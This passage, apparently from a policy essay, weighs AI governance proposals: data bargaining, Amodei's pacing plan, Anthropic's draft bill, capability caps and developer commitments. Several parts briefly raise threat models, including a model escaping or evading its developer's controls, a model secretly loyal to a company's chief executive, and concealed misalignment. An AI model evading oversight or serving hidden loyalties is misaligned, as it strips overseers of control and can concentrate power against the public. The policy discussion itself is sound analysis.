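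Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree on a price may be breaking antitrust law. The paper proposes that regulators create "safe harbours", rules that define when joint bargaining is legal. It also calls for research into better ways to estimate how much a set of data contributes to a model. Its two main alternatives to joint bargaining are regulation, which AI companies have the political influence to weaken, and open models, which help less if the best models stay closed or if only rich companies can profit from open ones.

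People have tried parts of this. Danish publishers negotiate with technology companies through a joint organisation. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books. The settlement provided compensation for past copying but no control over future models.

The paper also argues that developers who work closely with data organisations will understand their systems better and predict harms more accurately. That understanding might help a little with biased or unreliable answers, but it is hard to see how it would stop a highly capable model from escaping. The proposal also depends on developers needing new human data. If they can improve models mainly through automatically graded tasks, or already have copies of the data they need, a data strike would have little effect. If data becomes expensive, the largest companies will find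 it easiest to pay.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's bill

Laws to prevent loss of control also determine who has power over AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require frontier developers to assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block dangerous training as well as releases.

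Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait as an experiment. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the waiting periods would delay automation. If the longer one began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the idea but thinks that safety needs many years of slower progress, which would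 require an agreement with China.

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

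To block a model, the government would also have to convince a federal court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would give no deference to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

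Safety advocates had two other main objections. Evaluators would need no licence, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft would also override state laws such as California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, would do the same, but it sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would never let the commerce department set such standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

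Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's November plan, which includes licensed testers, is closer to what the critics wanted.

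Someone who fears a powerful government has a reason to support the court requirement. Seven months before the leak, Hegseth had punished Anthropic for refusing to let the defence department use Claude without limits. An official who could block any model could threaten other companies in the same way, and an independent court would make that harder. But the draft would do little about a developer that seized power itself. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive has not evaded the developer's controls, so it seems the model could be blocked only if it also helped with a weapon or a cyberattack.

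Whistleblower protection would help more in that case. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. If better protection raised each plotter's chance of warning the authorities from 5% to 10%, the chance of a ten-person plot staying secret would fall from about 60% to about 35%. It would also help an employee who discovered that a company was hiding evidence of misalignment. But it would do less as AI replaced the employees who might speak up.

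### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small firms with many custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $20 million would spend half. But a law can exempt small developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's outline is also for frontier companies. The drawback of an exemption is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

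The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits would be relatively cheap for Anthropic, but a waiting period could reduce its lead, since the rule would apply first to whichever company had the strongest new model. The October draft looks more self-interested because it protected Anthropic from state laws and federal officials. An industry can also capture regulation by keeping rules weak, so opposing new rules is not evidence of independence.

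Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks. But Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. A company that slowed down much more on its own would lose customers to competitors.

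Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. This objection is a reason to have legislators and independent experts write the rules, but it doesn't require rejecting an idea because Anthropic proposed it.

### Agreeing a pace and sharing access

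In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

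The letter asks for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. States would need ways to check how much computing power each developer uses and for what, and nobody has yet tried this across countries. Gan's model suggests that a common limit could greatly reduce the danger, but the model covers only three companies and assumes they all comply.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.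 Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

A cap on capability could also limit concentrated power by preventing any developer from pulling years ahead in secret, but only if inspectors could examine private models. An agreed pace could still lock in today's hierarchy, with the leaders staying ahead and everyone else bound by limits they had no part in setting.

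The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an imperfect precedent for a fairer bargain over AI. Most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, but they have not disarmed. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a similar exchange for AI, in which countries that adopt safety rules share in its benefits.

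Governments already share computing capacity on a small scale. The United States began a pilot programme for researchers in 2024, and India subsidises chips for its universities and start-ups. Neither provides nearly enough to compete with a frontier developer. Sharing capacity to run existing models would probably add little to the risk of losing control of AI. But if governments shared enough for many more countries to train frontier models, they would add competitors to the race to build them. Access through a foreign company's servers avoids this, but the company or its government can cut it off.

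The table summarises who would gain from each proposal and how it would affect the risk of losing control.

| Proposal | Tried so far | Who gains | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | In experiments | The public and outside auditors | Lower |
| Law-following AI | Mostly a proposal | Legislators and courts | Lower |
| Rules against helping seize power | In Claude, with exceptions | The public, but also the developer that writes the rules | Could go either way |
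| Competition policy | Yes | Smaller developers and customers | May be higher |
| Capital taxes | Yes, but many countries dropped them | Governments and people who receive the money | Little change |
| Public or citizen ownership | Yes, with oil money | Citizens, or the officials who vote the shares | Could go either way |
| Bargaining over data | In part | Writers, researchers and artists | Little change |
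| Outside testing and power to block training | Testing, mostly by consent | Evaluators and officials | Lower |
| Whistleblower protection | In California | Employees and the public | Lower |
| Shared computing capacity | On a small scale | Researchers and poorer countries | Higher if it adds frontier developers |
| Agreed pacing | Only in voluntary steps | Possibly the current leaders | Lower |

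### What developers have committed themselves to

Altman often warns about concentrated power. In an August interview, he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI, and that people who fear AI escaping human control could give up too much liberty for safety. OpenAI's most powerful models are closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025 (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*). In September, Altman named concentrated power and the loss of AI alignment as the two main dangers (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

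OpenAI's promises about concentrated power have become less specific. Its 2018 charter makes a general pledge not to "unduly concentrate power", but it also commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This commitment would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

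*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and says that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI. The April document doesn't list those decisions or say who should make them, and it doesn't repeat the promise to stop competing. It adds that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, and that it will explain any changes to its principles.

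OpenAI's old promise would have made a reckless race less likely, but it could also have concentrated power by combining two leading developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The company can defend either position, but it cannot fully follow both, because combining leading developers reduces competition.

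Anthropic's recent commitments are more concrete, since outsiders could check whether evaluators have access or whether 14 days have passed. But they are still voluntary and deal mainly with loss of control. None limits how large a share of the economy Anthropic may control or which governments it may supply. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure that every company complies, and eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

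Outsiders can enforce a few of OpenAI's commitments. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its non-profit foundation would keep control of the business, including the power to appoint the business's directors. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the business's board. The agreements help determine who controls OpenAI, but they don't limit how powerful it may become.
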